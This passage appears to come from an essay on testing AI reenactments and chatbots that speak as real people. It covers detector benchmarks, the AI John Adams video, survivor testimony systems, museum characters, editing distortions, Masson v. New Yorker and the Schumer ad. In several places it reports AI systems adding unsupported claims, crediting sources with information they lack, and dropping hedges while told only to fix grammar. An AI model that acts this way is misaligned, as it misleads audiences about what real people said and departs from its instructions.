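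A larger and more recent comparison shows why a single accuracy figure is not enough to choose a detector. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 9,852 items covering five kinds of error. The kind closest to a reenactment check, with 2,675 items, was text that conflicts with a supplied source or lacks support in it. Five of the models were decision models, which return only a verdict and a probability. The sixth was gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose language model.

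On the source-based items, gpt-6-sol and two of the decision models, Perplexity Decider and jev, all had balanced accuracies between 82.5% and 82.7%. Their mistakes were quite different. The general-purpose model missed 5.9% of the bad texts and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the good ones. Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. Suppose a studio checks 100 scripts, ten of which contain an added claim, and the detectors do as well on scripts as they did on the benchmark:

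| Detector | Bad scripts caught | Bad scripts missed | Clean scripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 9 | 1 | 26 |
| jev | 8 | 2 | 13 |
| Perplexity Decider | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The studio should probably accept the 26 false alarms, because someone can check each one against the transcript in a few minutes, whereas a miss attributes invented words to a real person. The decision models were far cheaper (about nine cents for all 2,675 items with Perplexity Decider, compared with about eleven dollars), but the saving is trivial at that scale.

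Older language models wrote the benchmark texts, which were answers, summaries and descriptions of data, and none was a first-person script. Liu and colleagues' ranking of detectors also changed with the kind of error. A studio can't assume that the benchmark rates apply to its own scripts, so it would have to plant some additions in them and count how many the detector finds.

All of these figures are measured against human labels, which are often wrong. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two standard collections of labelled summaries. Each model agreed with the human labels 86% to 89% of the time, depending on the collection, and the two models agreed with each other more often. Two people then reviewed the disputed cases. Where both models had contradicted the original label, the reviewers sided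 with the models 71% of the time in one collection and 87% in the other.

The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. They disagreed with each other on 12% of the disputed cases in one collection and 17% in the other. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) also found ambiguous items and wrong labels in fact-checking benchmarks.

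FaithBench's annotators also had trouble agreeing. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, Bao and colleagues measured 0.75 for summaries that were either clean or clearly wrong, and 0.58 when they included borderline cases. Those scores came after the annotators had discussed their differences. When they worked alone, some batches of annotators agreed no better than chance. A detector that agrees with one careful reader 85% of the time may be doing about as well as a second careful reader would.

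### True additions and invented apologies

Most of these detectors are designed to find false or misleading information, but a reenactment can depart from the source record without containing any. Suppose the film-maker finds an invoice proving that the garage had signed off the brakes that week. The line "The garage had just signed them off" is then known to be true, but the witness still never said it. If she knew about the inspection, her failure to mention it might be important.

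Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, state the difference formally. Let R be a reference answer, and write R ⊨ c when R gives enough evidence for a claim c. A text fails each test under these conditions:

- Faithfulness: it contains at least one claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
- Factual correctness: it contains at least one claim that R contradicts, or at least one specific claim that is false.

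False additions and contradictions fail both the faithfulness test and the factual correctness test, while a true addition fails only the faithfulness test. A reenactment needs the faithfulness test, with R ⊨ c read as "the record shows that the person said c".

An automatic judge may not apply the test its user had in mind. Valjakka and colleagues had seven language models judge 900 short answers to general-knowledge questions. A person had already labelled each answer for factual correctness. When prompted to check faithfulness to the reference, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 answers that the person had accepted, and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to ask about factual correctness, the numbers fell to 76 and 54.

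Valjakka and colleagues counted these flags as errors because they were looking for false answers. Many of the flags must have been objections to true but unrequested detail. In a follow-up test, deleting such detail from the answers cut the false-alarm rate from 53% to 23%. For a reenactment, GPT-5.4's behaviour under the faithfulness prompt is much closer to what the film-maker wants, while Claude Opus 4.7 would probably have let many true additions through. These results show that "Is this faithful to the source?" is too vague an instruction, but they don't show which model is better. The film-maker should tell the judge to flag anything that the record does not show the person saying, even if it is true.

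The same conflict appears in FaithBench, which classes errors as "benign" when they add something the source does not support but readers would accept or welcome. In about a fifth of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, the worst error was benign. Such additions are a minor fault in a summary, or even help the reader, but in a reenactment they may do more damage than crude inventions because audiences have no reason to doubt them.

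Some additions cannot be fact-checked. For example, a reenactment might add "I am so sorry" before testimony that otherwise matches the transcript. *VERISCORE* (2024), a method for checking long generated texts, extracts only verifiable claims about events and states, and ignores advice, fiction and subjective opinion. It would very likely skip the apology, even though an apology may be the most consequential thing a witness says. It might also skip "I wish I had checked them" from the testimony itself. The only claim left would then be "I never told him the brakes were safe", and the reenactment would get a perfect score of one out of one.

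Restating each line as a claim about what the person said solves most of this problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) counts a statement of the form "X says Y" as checkable even when Y is speculation. "The witness said that she was sorry" can therefore be checked against the transcript, which contains no apology, so the score drops to two out of three. Questions, which Rashkin and colleagues left for later work, can be restated the same way. "Wasn't the garage supposed to check them?" becomes "The witness asked whether the garage was supposed to check the brakes", and the transcript contains no such question.

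How close a reenactment's wording must be to the source depends on what the audience will believe they are hearing, so an entailment model can't determine the limit. "I do wish I'd checked them" plainly reports what the witness said. "I regret not checking them" is probably close enough for a summary, though it sounds stiffer than she did. "I blame myself" goes too far, but a lenient judge might accept it as a paraphrase.

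### John Adams and the modern slogan

All of these tests apply to the script of the White House's *John Adams* (2025), a video that went online on 26 June. The video is part of the Founders Museum, which the White House created with PragerU, a conservative media organization. According to The Washington Times (2025), the exhibition has 82 paintings of people and events from the American Revolution, with codes that link to short videos or essays, and AI makes some of the painted figures talk.

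The generated Adams says that facts are stubborn things and that our wishes and inclinations cannot alter them, then adds, "In other words, friend, facts do not care about our feelings" (quoted by Santiago Cortes in ArtReview). The first part comes from Adams's defence of the British soldiers tried after the Boston Massacre of 1770. The second is a slogan that, according to Gizmodo, conservative commentators such as Ben Shapiro popularized in the 2010s. Shapiro is also a PragerU presenter. PragerU's chief executive, Marissa Streit, told NPR (2025) that White House experts and PragerU scholars had worked together on the videos and drawn on widely referenced historical sources.

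A word-by-word comparison finds the slogan immediately, since all 11 words of that sentence are insertions. It also penalizes the genuine part. Adams's sentence has 27 words in the usual printed text. The video shortens it to 19, leaving out "the dictates of our passions" and the final "and evidence". This fairly mild abridgement takes eight deletions and one substitution, which gives an error rate of 33%.

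A claim-based test would probably pass the whole speech. Its claims are that facts are stubborn, that wishes and inclinations cannot alter them, and that they do not care about our feelings. An entailment model or a language model could reasonably classify the last claim as following from what Adams said about passions, so all three would count as supported. The script even presents the slogan as a paraphrase, with "in other words".

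The video has Adams say "facts don't care about your feelings" in the first person and apparently in his own voice, and anyone who knows the slogan will associate it with a side in present-day American politics. A defender of the video could similarly say that the slogan merely puts an old thought into modern English and that Adams would have agreed with it, and perhaps he would have. But a historian who wrote "Adams thought, as Ben Shapiro might put it, that facts don't care about your feelings" would be making a comparison, and readers could see who was making it. Viewers of the video can't tell where the quotation ends, and someone who had never heard the slogan might think Adams coined it.

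The slogan and the abridged quotation both pass a test of meaning and fail a word-for-word comparison. But the abridgement does little more than leave words out, whereas the slogan gives Adams a sentence he never said, even though the record supports the thought behind it. Under the strict standard for scripts, the slogan must be cut or given to a narrator.

The video has a smaller discrepancy that a re-transcription check would also have found. Gizmodo noticed that the voice says "our feelings" while the captions have "your feelings", as the slogan usually does. The mismatch is one word in 11, an error rate of 9%, but it changes the meaning, since "our" includes the speaker in the warning and "your" aims it at someone else. The check would not have shown which version the makers intended. NPR quoted the generated Adams as saying "your".

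AI reenactments have continued to appear since the exhibition opened. In July, Bader (2026) reported in *Taxpayer-Funded 250th Anniversary Group Pushes AI Slop to Whitewash US History* that Freedom 250, a publicly funded group marking the anniversary of American independence, had shared a video of an AI-generated Adams using catchphrases of the modern right.

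## Systems that answer in a real person's name

The generated John Adams recites a fixed speech, so a historian can compare it with Adams's own words once, before anyone watches. If visitors could question him, the software would have to interpret each question, find what the record holds on the subject and turn that into a reply. It would also have to handle questions the record doesn't address, which are common because visitors don't know what the record covers.

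Suppose the film-maker turns the brakes testimony into a museum exhibit, and a visitor asks the witness, "Did he ask you to check them?" Neither of her two sentences answers that question. The meaning of a reply also depends on the question. "No" means something different after "Did you tell him the brakes were safe?" than after "Did you know they were worn?", so a checker has to judge the question and the reply together.

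### Playing recorded answers

The USC Shoah Foundation makes interactive testimonies of Holocaust survivors in which nothing the survivor says is generated. An interviewer asks a survivor about 1,000 questions, and each answer becomes a separate video clip. When a visitor asks a question, software plays the clip that fits best. The foundation promises survivors not to edit or alter their answers. *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs* (Gamber, 2025) reports that more than a dozen museums use these testimonies. *Holocaust survivor Aaron Elster still telling his story in death* (CBS News, 2026) describes how visitors to one of them, the Illinois Holocaust Museum, can question Elster's recorded testimony eight years after his death.

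When people talk with recordings of a Holocaust survivor, only the match between question and clip is new, but a bad match can make the survivor appear to claim something false. The first survivor to take part was Pinchas Gutter. *How Many Utterances Are Needed to Support Time-Offset Interaction?* (Artstein, Leuski and colleagues, 2015) describes a test in which about 120 people talked to his recordings while hidden operators chose among some 1,400 clips. The clips directly addressed at least 58% of what people asked, and the team then recorded more to fill the gaps.

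Traum, Georgila and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Processing for Time-Offset Interaction*, replaced the operators with a program. It chose a suitable direct answer for 60% to 66% of the test questions and a wrong one for 10% to 16%. The rest got an indirect answer or a stock line. Speech recognition and language software have improved greatly since then, so these rates are mainly of historical interest, but one kind of failure remains. A recognizer in the study transcribed "Where is Lodz?" as "Where is lunch?" If the program had then played a clip about food, the answer would have been wrong even though every word was Gutter's.

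The stock lines are a subtler problem. Gutter seldom said "I don't know" in his interviews, so the team had to coax such lines out of him, for example by asking him questions and telling him not to answer directly. When the program finds no good match, it first plays a clip of Gutter asking the visitor to repeat the question. If it fails again, it plays one of him saying that he doesn't know. A visitor who asks about something Gutter remembered well, but that no clip covers, will therefore hear him say that he doesn't know. A caption explaining that the recordings don't cover the question would avoid this.

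Otherwise the design is easy to check. The foundation's staff read the logs and, where the software chose a poor clip, link the question to a better one. A museum could also show visitors the question the survivor was originally answering.

Some German institutions want to do more than play recordings. Ginsburg (2026), in *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?*, attacks the Social Democratic Party for using AI to make a victim of Nazi persecution speak, and warns that others are planning AI avatars of witnesses.

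### Retrieving passages and rewording them

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the record for the passages closest to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. A checker can compare the answer with the passages, provided they come from the record.

The talking Van Gogh in *Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI* (Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola, 2025) does not meet that condition. The sources were a 976-page biography and 863 letters that Van Gogh wrote or received. A language model, instructed to act as a screenwriter, turned them into 1,774 first-person "memories", and a second model labelled each with a date, a place and emotions. To answer a question, the system usually retrieves three memories and passes them to a language model.

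The screenwriting step adds claims before anyone asks the character a question. In the paper's example, the source text mentions that Van Gogh was isolated in Arles in the summer of 1888 and that his brother Theo urged him to paint more slowly. In the resulting memory, Van Gogh asks, "But how can I deny the fervor that fuels my existence?", a thought that does not appear in the source text. More than half of the memories come from the biography, so the character also presents his biographers' conclusions as his own memories.

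Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola put 60 questions to this system and to a plain one that retrieved the original passages. They then calculated faithfulness scores, checking the claims in each answer against the retrieved text:

| Language model | Rewritten memories | Original passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

Even with GPT-4, about a quarter of the claims had no support in the memories the system had just retrieved. The comparison between the columns is also less fair than it looks, because each system's answers were checked against its own retrieved text. If the character repeated the line about fervor, it would be scored as faithful, although the biography doesn't contain it. The system also stores its replies and can retrieve them later in the same conversation, so an invented claim could become the source for later ones.

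No people rated the answers, and the models are now old. Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola acknowledge that the score doesn't test whether the retrieved text is accurate. A museum that wanted to know how far the character strays from Van Gogh would have to compare its answers with his letters.

### Composing in character

*A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (Wampfler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes Digital Einstein. The system has no source record to retrieve from, because its memory holds past conversations and none of Einstein's papers or letters. GPT-4o composes the replies from snippets of those conversations, instructions about Einstein's character, and a description of the visitor and the scene. A smaller backup model was trained on conversations that GPT-4o wrote on 62 topics. Visitors can also move physical sliders to change Einstein's personality, including how neurotic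 he is, and there is no way to tell which setting matches the record.

A model can play a real person convincingly without being faithful to what that person wrote. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B was instructed to be a figure such as Darwin and stayed in character every time the researchers asked about its identity. They also tested claims that are now known to be false but that the person or his contemporaries would probably have believed, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light. That claim fits Darwin's period, but whether a model playing him is faithful in making it depends on whether he ever wrote it, which the researchers did not set out to check.

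The three designs leave a checker with different things to compare:

| Design | From the person | New | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded answers | Words, voice and manner | The match with the visitor's question | The visitor's question and the interviewer's |
| Reworded passages | The substance, if the model keeps to it | The wording, and anything the model adds | Each claim and the original passage |
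| Free composition | Possibly nothing | Potentially everything | Each claim and the whole record |

Many services for the bereaved mix these designs. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes a voice that the company Eternos made with Michael Bommer, who was dying of cancer. He recorded 300 phrases for the voice and gave autobiographical answers, but the system also uses commercial language models to answer new questions. His family could hear a reply in his voice without knowing whether he had supplied it. The replies of James Vlahos's "Dadbot" were easier to trace. Vlahos recorded about twelve hours of interviews with his dying father, then wrote the conversation paths himself and linked them to his father's stories. When the archive had no answer, the bot's awkward response made that fairly obvious.

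### Visitors prefer the chatbots that invent

The safest designs are not the most popular. In *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material for an Interactive Museum Installation*, Engstrøm and Løvlie (2025) used ChatGPT to give voices to mannequins of striking nineteenth-century workers at the Worker's Museum in Copenhagen. All three characters had the museum's historical material, but they differed in what they did when it didn't contain an answer. Lars gave a stock reply that he knew nothing about that, Jørgen changed the subject to something the material covered, and Erik had no instructions for such cases.

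Ten people tried the chatbots, eight aged 12 to 28 and two from the museum's education team, with a researcher typing their questions into ChatGPT. Most preferred Erik. The two museum employees had worried about misinformation beforehand, but they also soon tired of Lars, who couldn't name his favourite food or say whether he had a pet. In *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), a later account of the work, Løvlie writes that visitors and staff "liked the chatbot better, the less we restricted it".

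Across 108 questions, the researchers found no factual errors but ten departures from the instructions. In several sessions, a character credited the museum's sources with information they didn't contain. In a second round, three 14-year-old girls asked 38 questions of two new characters, one based on a novel and the other on factual articles. The researchers counted five departures, including cases where the character based on articles talked about children it had made up. The girls could not clearly tell how the two characters' answers differed.

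Thirteen testers, most or all of them from the researchers' own networks, are too few to establish what museum visitors in general want. The absence of factual errors is also only weakly reassuring, because Erik is an invented character and any favourite food that suited the period would be right for him. If the brakes witness named a favourite food, the exhibit would be attributing a statement to a real woman.

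The National Gallery of Denmark faced the same choice with a real person, the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen. Its chatbot spoke as her and could draw only on curated sources. Løvlie reports that it couldn't answer most of the questions visitors might ask, so the museum printed cards with questions the chatbot could answer. He concludes that museums should present such characters openly as fiction, which suits a mannequin. If a museum did this with the brakes witness, its reenactment of her would become a character in a similar situation.

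### What providers disclose

Few providers explain in public which of these designs they use. Shi and DiFranzo inspected the public pages of 93 systems, including landing pages, terms of service and app-store listings, and classified how each limited what its representation could say:

| What the public pages showed | Systems |
|---|---|
| Fixed scripts or recordings | 45 |
| Answers grounded in sources | 4 |
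| General safeguards on the model, with no clear link to sources | 17 |
| Unclear | 16 |
| No visible policy | 11 |

The 45 are less encouraging than they look because the 93 audited systems include 24 static memorials to people, which mostly hold fixed text and pictures, and 17 services for dead pets. Of the 53 systems that represent dead people, 34 gave adequate information about their sources. If those 34 include all 24 static memorials, only 10 of the other 29 services gave adequate information. The sample also contains 23 persona and voice-cloning tools that people could use for reenactments, and 19 of those had little or no usable information.

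Shi and DiFranzo read only public pages and did not create accounts or test any replies, so their audit can't show whether a service's answers keep to its sources, whatever its page says. One person did the classifying, and the searches were mainly in English. The audit is good evidence that an outsider usually can't find out where a generated answer came from. Learning how often such answers go beyond the record would require asking the systems questions.

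### Questions the record cannot answer

The film-maker can test the brakes exhibit by mixing questions that the testimony answers with questions that it doesn't:

| Question | Right response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Did you tell him the brakes were safe? | She never told him so | "The testimony doesn't cover that" |
| Did he ask you to check them? | The testimony doesn't cover that | "Yes, but I forgot" |
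| What did you say when he asked you to check them? | The testimony mentions no such request | "I said I would" |
| Are you sorry? | She wished she had checked the brakes | "I am so sorry" |

The third question is a trap, since a system may accept the request as a fact and carry on from there.

When the system declines to answer a question, a narrator or caption should say so. If a visitor asks whether the driver wanted the brakes checked and the witness's voice says "I don't know," the system has her testify about her memory. In a real deposition, that would count as an answer, and lawyers might argue about it.

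The results should report two rates: how often the system invents an answer to an unanswerable question, and how often it refuses an answerable one. Suppose the film-maker tests two versions of the exhibit on 20 questions of each kind. The talkative version answers all 20 answerable questions correctly but invents replies to 12 of the unanswerable ones. The cautious version invents only one reply but refuses 11 answerable questions. Both respond correctly to 28 of the 40 questions, or 70%, but the talkative version attributes 12 invented replies to the witness. The film-maker should choose the cautious version and then reduce its unnecessary refusals.

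A clean result on a few questions proves little. A system that invents an answer to one unanswerable question in ten would still have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of inventing nothing when asked 20 of them. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the film-maker would need to ask about 300 unanswerable questions and find no invented answers.

The questions should come from visitors, because the makers already know what the record covers and will tend to ask about that. *How to Make Museums More Interactive?* (Kucia, Grabek and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that played an invented art curator. It used 226 documents to answer visitors' spoken questions and judged how relevant each question was to the exhibition. A trial run of the brakes exhibit could collect and sort visitors' questions in a similar way.

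Published evaluations have mostly neglected questions that the source record can't answer. The Van Gogh evaluation included one, about a date on which nothing notable had happened, and the character rightly said it had no particular memory of it. Traum and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of their test set, so their error rates don't show how often the system answered with a recording of Gutter when he had never addressed the question.

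### Asking again after altering the record

A right answer may still come from the wrong place. A language model knows a great deal about Van Gogh before it sees any letters, and Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola suspect that this is why GPT-4 answered about as well from plain passages as from their rewritten memories. The film-maker can find out whether the exhibit relies on the testimony by changing a copy of the transcript and asking the same question again:

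| First sentence of the transcript | Right answer to "Did you tell him the brakes were safe?" |
|---|---|
| "I never told him the brakes were safe." | No |
| "I told him the brakes were safe." | Yes |
| Deleted | The testimony doesn't cover that |

If the exhibit answers "No" with all three versions of the transcript, its answer doesn't depend on the transcript. The model may be guessing that a witness in a lawsuit would say no. The film-maker should start a new conversation for each version, because the system may otherwise repeat its earlier reply. With a famous person, the answer more likely comes from the model's training. Suppose someone changed Arles to Nantes throughout Van Gogh's sources and the character still said he was in Arles in 1888. The answer would be historically correct, but it would show that the system wasn't using the sources.

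Generated answers can also change by chance, so the test needs a control in which the film-maker asks the same questions with the transcript unchanged. Suppose the film-maker alters 20 passages one at a time and the answers change as they should in 18 cases. If the answers also change in five of 20 control cases, some of the 18 may be due to chance. The film-maker should run the test in text only, because a stray audio file of the witness's cloned voice admitting that she had called the brakes safe could do real harm.

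A museum with filmed testimony should remove a clip rather than alter it, because altering a recorded answer would fake it. The system should then tell the visitor that it has no answer. If it plays the next-best clip instead, its confidence threshold for choosing clips is too low.

A system can pass the altered-source test and still add to the record. When asked about the second version of the transcript, the exhibit might reply, "Yes, I told him they were safe, and I knew they weren't." The answer has changed from no to yes, as it should, but neither version contains the admission that she knew. The film-maker therefore also has to check every claim in the replies, including those that pass.

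## Cuts, reordering and altered quotations

Checking each claim in a script against the transcript will catch an admission the witness never made, but it won't catch a script that misleads using only her own sentences. Most reenactments are much shorter than their records, so an editor has to choose which lines to keep and how to arrange them. The editor can change the message without adding a word by leaving lines out, reordering them, joining lines from different times, or repeating them.

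The two sentences of the brakes testimony are too short to show all of these. Suppose the transcript is longer and the witness gave these answers in this order:

1. "I never told him the brakes were safe."
2. "I wish I had checked them."
3. "I doubt it would have made any difference."
4. "He picked up the car on Friday."
5. "My sister told me the brakes were squealing."
6. "I was in a hurry that morning."

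She gave answer 6 an hour after the rest, when the lawyer asked why she had left her phone at home.

| Operation | Script | What an audience may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out | Line 2 without line 3 | A check would have prevented the crash |
| Reordering | Line 5, then line 4 | She knew about the squeal and let him take the car |
| Joining | Line 2, then line 6 | She skipped the check because she was in a hurry |
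| Repeating | Line 2 three times | She cannot stop blaming herself |

The reordering misleads because listeners assume people describe events in the order they happened. In the joined version, listeners take "that morning" to mean the morning she should have checked the brakes.

All four scripts would normally get a perfect faithfulness score, since the record supports every claim. Software that read lines 2 and 6 together might extract and flag the claim that hurry stopped her from checking, but most claim checkers split sentences up before judging them.

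*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) measured how often summaries made only of copied text mislead. Sixteen systems each summarized 100 news articles by copying out sentences or parts of sentences, and annotators found at least one problem in 30% of the 1,600 summaries. In one article, climbers leave thousands of pounds of trash on Mount Everest, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans to clean it up. One summary left out the trash, so "that's why" seemed to mean that the team was going because most climbers never reach the summit.

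All the systems kept the sentences in their original order, so the 30% doesn't include any problems caused by reordering. Copying an article's first three sentences caused the fewest problems, which suggests that an unbroken excerpt is safer than separately chosen sentences. The systems are old, but human editors could introduce the same faults because the faults come from cutting.

### Measuring coverage, order and proportion

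To find omissions, a checker has to work from the record to the script. Someone lists the record's main points before editing starts, and then calculates:

coverage = main points that the script keeps / main points in the record

If lines 1 to 5 each make a main point, a script of lines 1 and 2 covers 40% of the main points. Low coverage is not a fault in itself, because any excerpt leaves out most of a deposition. Coverage also falls by the same amount whether the script omits line 3 or line 4, although line 3 qualifies line 2. The film-maker should therefore note which lines qualify others, and count line 2 as covered only if the script also includes line 3.

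A standard measure of order, Kendall's tau, looks at every pair of lines and counts the pairs that the script reverses:

τ = 1 − 2 × (reversed pairs / all pairs)

Six lines make 15 pairs. Swapping lines 4 and 5 reverses only one pair, so τ is 0.87, close to the 1 given to an unchanged order, even though the witness now seems to have known about the squeal in advance. Moving lines 4 and 5 together to the beginning does much less harm but reverses six pairs, and τ falls to 0.20. A list of the reversed pairs is more useful than the score. The film-maker also needs a list of joins, the places where adjacent lines in the script are not adjacent in the record, and should read each join with the lawyer's questions restored.

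Repeating a line gives it a larger share of the script than it has in the record. Regret takes up one of the six lines in this transcript, or 17%. If line 2 appears three times in the script, regret takes up three of eight lines, or 38%. A short film can't keep every proportion of a long record, but shortening a record never requires repeating a line, so a checker can flag any line that occurs more often in the script than in the record.

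For longer texts, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, divided each source into thirds and scored how similar the summary was to each third. Between 4% and 6% of summaries of news interviews leaned clearly towards the beginning of the source. The same method would reveal a film that ignored the second half of a deposition, but probably not the loss of one short qualification.

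### What happens when a language model condenses a text

None of these measures shows whether a cut changes what people conclude. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models in place of human readers. Two models judged whether company filings and transcripts of earnings calls were good, neutral or bad news for investors, then judged versions that another model had cut to under 5% of the original length. The judgement changed for 24.9% of the calls and 31.5% of the filings.

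Models changed their judgement in 5.7% and 7.0% of cases when they reread the same text, so most of the changes came from the condensing. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the condensed versions. Restoring the missing context reversed 37% of the changed judgements, while adding the same number of other facts reversed 16% to 19%. An instruction to keep qualifications reduced the changes to 22.1% for calls and 21.2% for filings, still about three to four times the rereading rate.

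The film-maker could copy this design with people. Two groups would read the full transcript and a third would read the script. All three would answer the same question, such as whether the witness knew about the squeal before the driver took the car. The difference between the two transcript groups would show how much answers vary by chance.

Alessa and colleagues found that summaries of news interviews differed in sentiment from their sources in 22% to 26% of cases, mostly by moving between neutral and negative. Some of those differences may be mistakes by the model that classified the sentiment. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) estimated that about 53% of human-written summaries of political news steered readers towards one interpretation of an event, and that nearly all of the more capable models exceeded that rate. In one example, a person wrote that, according to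 a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey and water buffalo as burgers, while a system wrote of "a growing scandal" instead. The exact rates are uncertain because experts and the automatic judges agreed only moderately well (0.62, where 1 is perfect).

Models also tend to make claims stronger. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Expressed certainty changed in 12.5% to 75.3% of the rewrites, depending on the model and the task, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. When a Claude model repeatedly paraphrased medical sentences, certainty had increased in 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. A script that is polished several times may drift in the same way. People often disagreed about which version sounded more certain, but the study's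 automatic judge matched their average opinion better than a typical individual did.

In Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 broadened scientific conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, for example by moving a finding from the past tense to the present. The same kind of change would turn "I was in a hurry" into "I'm always in a hurry". Telling models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely than a plain request. The Claude models tested did not differ significantly from the original texts in how broadly they stated conclusions.

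A model asked only to fix grammar can still change the meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar dropped "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. Testimony contains many such small signs of doubt, and shortening a transcript can remove them. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a retrieval-based method of shortening video transcripts significantly reduced conversational hedges but not formal ones.

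A film-maker who uses a language model should therefore let it choose lines but not edit them. Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after early tests in which results got worse when a model revised condensed texts. A checker can then ask specific questions about the selection. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty, such as whether a summary overstates a conclusion by omitting words like "may" or "suggests".

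### Masson v. New Yorker and material changes

The writer Janet Malcolm taped more than 40 hours of interviews with the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson for an article in The New Yorker, and printed long passages of his speech in quotation marks. He sued for libel over passages that did not match the tapes. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court considered when an altered quotation is false enough to support a libel claim.

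The Court held that a deliberate alteration to a quotation is a knowing falsehood only if it causes "a material change in the meaning". It rejected Masson's argument that any deliberate change beyond correcting grammar was enough, because reporters have to tidy what people say. But it refused to excuse an altered quotation merely because it was a rational interpretation of the speaker's words, since readers take a quotation to be what the speaker said.

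Five of the six disputed passages failed this test at that stage. One involved a cut to Masson's account of how Kurt Eissler, the head of the Sigmund Freud Archives, urged him to keep quiet about being fired. In the article, Eissler calls silence "the honorable thing to do" and Masson comments that "he had the wrong man". On the tape, Masson says Eissler also told him that he would save face and might get his job back. Without that offer, Masson seems only to be refusing to behave honorably, when he was also turning down a reward.

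Defining "adds nothing" to mean that a reenactment may not materially change the meaning of what the person said would handle most editing well. Cutting line 3 of the brakes testimony, swapping lines 4 and 5, and joining lines 2 and 6 would all probably violate this rule. The Court noted that even an exact quotation can distort meaning when taken out of context, and it included meaning conveyed by the manner of expression. Repetition is harder to judge because the words and their literal meaning stay the same.

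But the rule allows changes that a reenactment should not make. In the passage the Court accepted, Masson says he took his family's old surname, Moussaieff, as a middle name because "it sounded better". On the tape he said that he "just liked it", but also that he was returning to his roots, and that his grandfather had dropped the name to hide his Jewishness. The Court found the difference immaterial because the gist was the same. If a reenactment used the published line, the cloned Masson would give a reason close to one he gave but leave out the return to his roots, which reveals more about him.

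Libel law also protects reputation, so it tolerates harmless inventions. Justice Byron White, who dissented in part, thought a judge would dismiss a claim if Malcolm had invented a remark by Masson about wearing contact lenses. A public figure also has to prove that the writer knew of the falsehood or was reckless about it. According to *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, an entry on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site, a jury eventually found some of the quotations false and one defamatory, but did not find recklessness. A false line in a reenactment misleads its audience even if no one is to blame.

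White thought that knowingly putting unspoken words in quotation marks was enough to show a deliberate falsehood. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." A writer unsure of the exact words could leave out the quotation marks. Someone making a cloned voice speak in the first person has no such option, so White's approach is better for the wording of a script. The majority's test is more useful for deciding whether a cut or reordering matters.

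### The Schumer advertisement

In October 2025, during a partial US government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) posted a 30-second ad featuring an AI-generated version of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) describes the generated Schumer grinning and repeatedly saying "Every day gets better for us". A narrator adds that the shutdown is making things worse and that "Democrats love it". The Associated Press (2025) reported that the ad includes real footage of service members queuing at a food bank.

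Schumer did say the sentence, in an interview published only as text. In Punchbowl News' *Why Schumer thinks Dems have momentum*, he then says that Democrats had prepared long in advance to make health care the central issue, while Republicans had expected them to give in within a day or two. Later he calls the shutdown "still a hard fight", which the reporters took to refer to the pain it was causing, and adds that "every day we're getting better and better" as the message sinks in.

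The NRSC defended the video by saying that it used Schumer's own words and was labelled as AI-generated. Its spokeswoman, Joanna Rodriguez, told NPR that the video let voters "see and hear how proud he is of his shutdown", and the NRSC press release described it as "visualizing" his comment. This defence has some merit. The Punchbowl reporters wrote that Schumer was as bullish as he had ever been about his strategy. He made the same point twice, and any reader of the interview would conclude that he thought the shutdown was helping his party.

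Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the committee could have shown the quotation over a picture of Schumer, as campaigns often do. He also thought people scrolling through social media could easily miss the small label in the corner. Reporters at right-leaning publications also objected.

Every word the generated Schumer speaks would pass a claim check, so the dispute is about the editing and the generated performance. In the interview, "better for us" refers to a political strategy. Without that explanation, and in the same film as a food-bank queue, it can sound like pleasure at other people's hardship. The film also repeats a sentence Schumer said only once, which makes him seem to gloat, and adds a grin that has no source.

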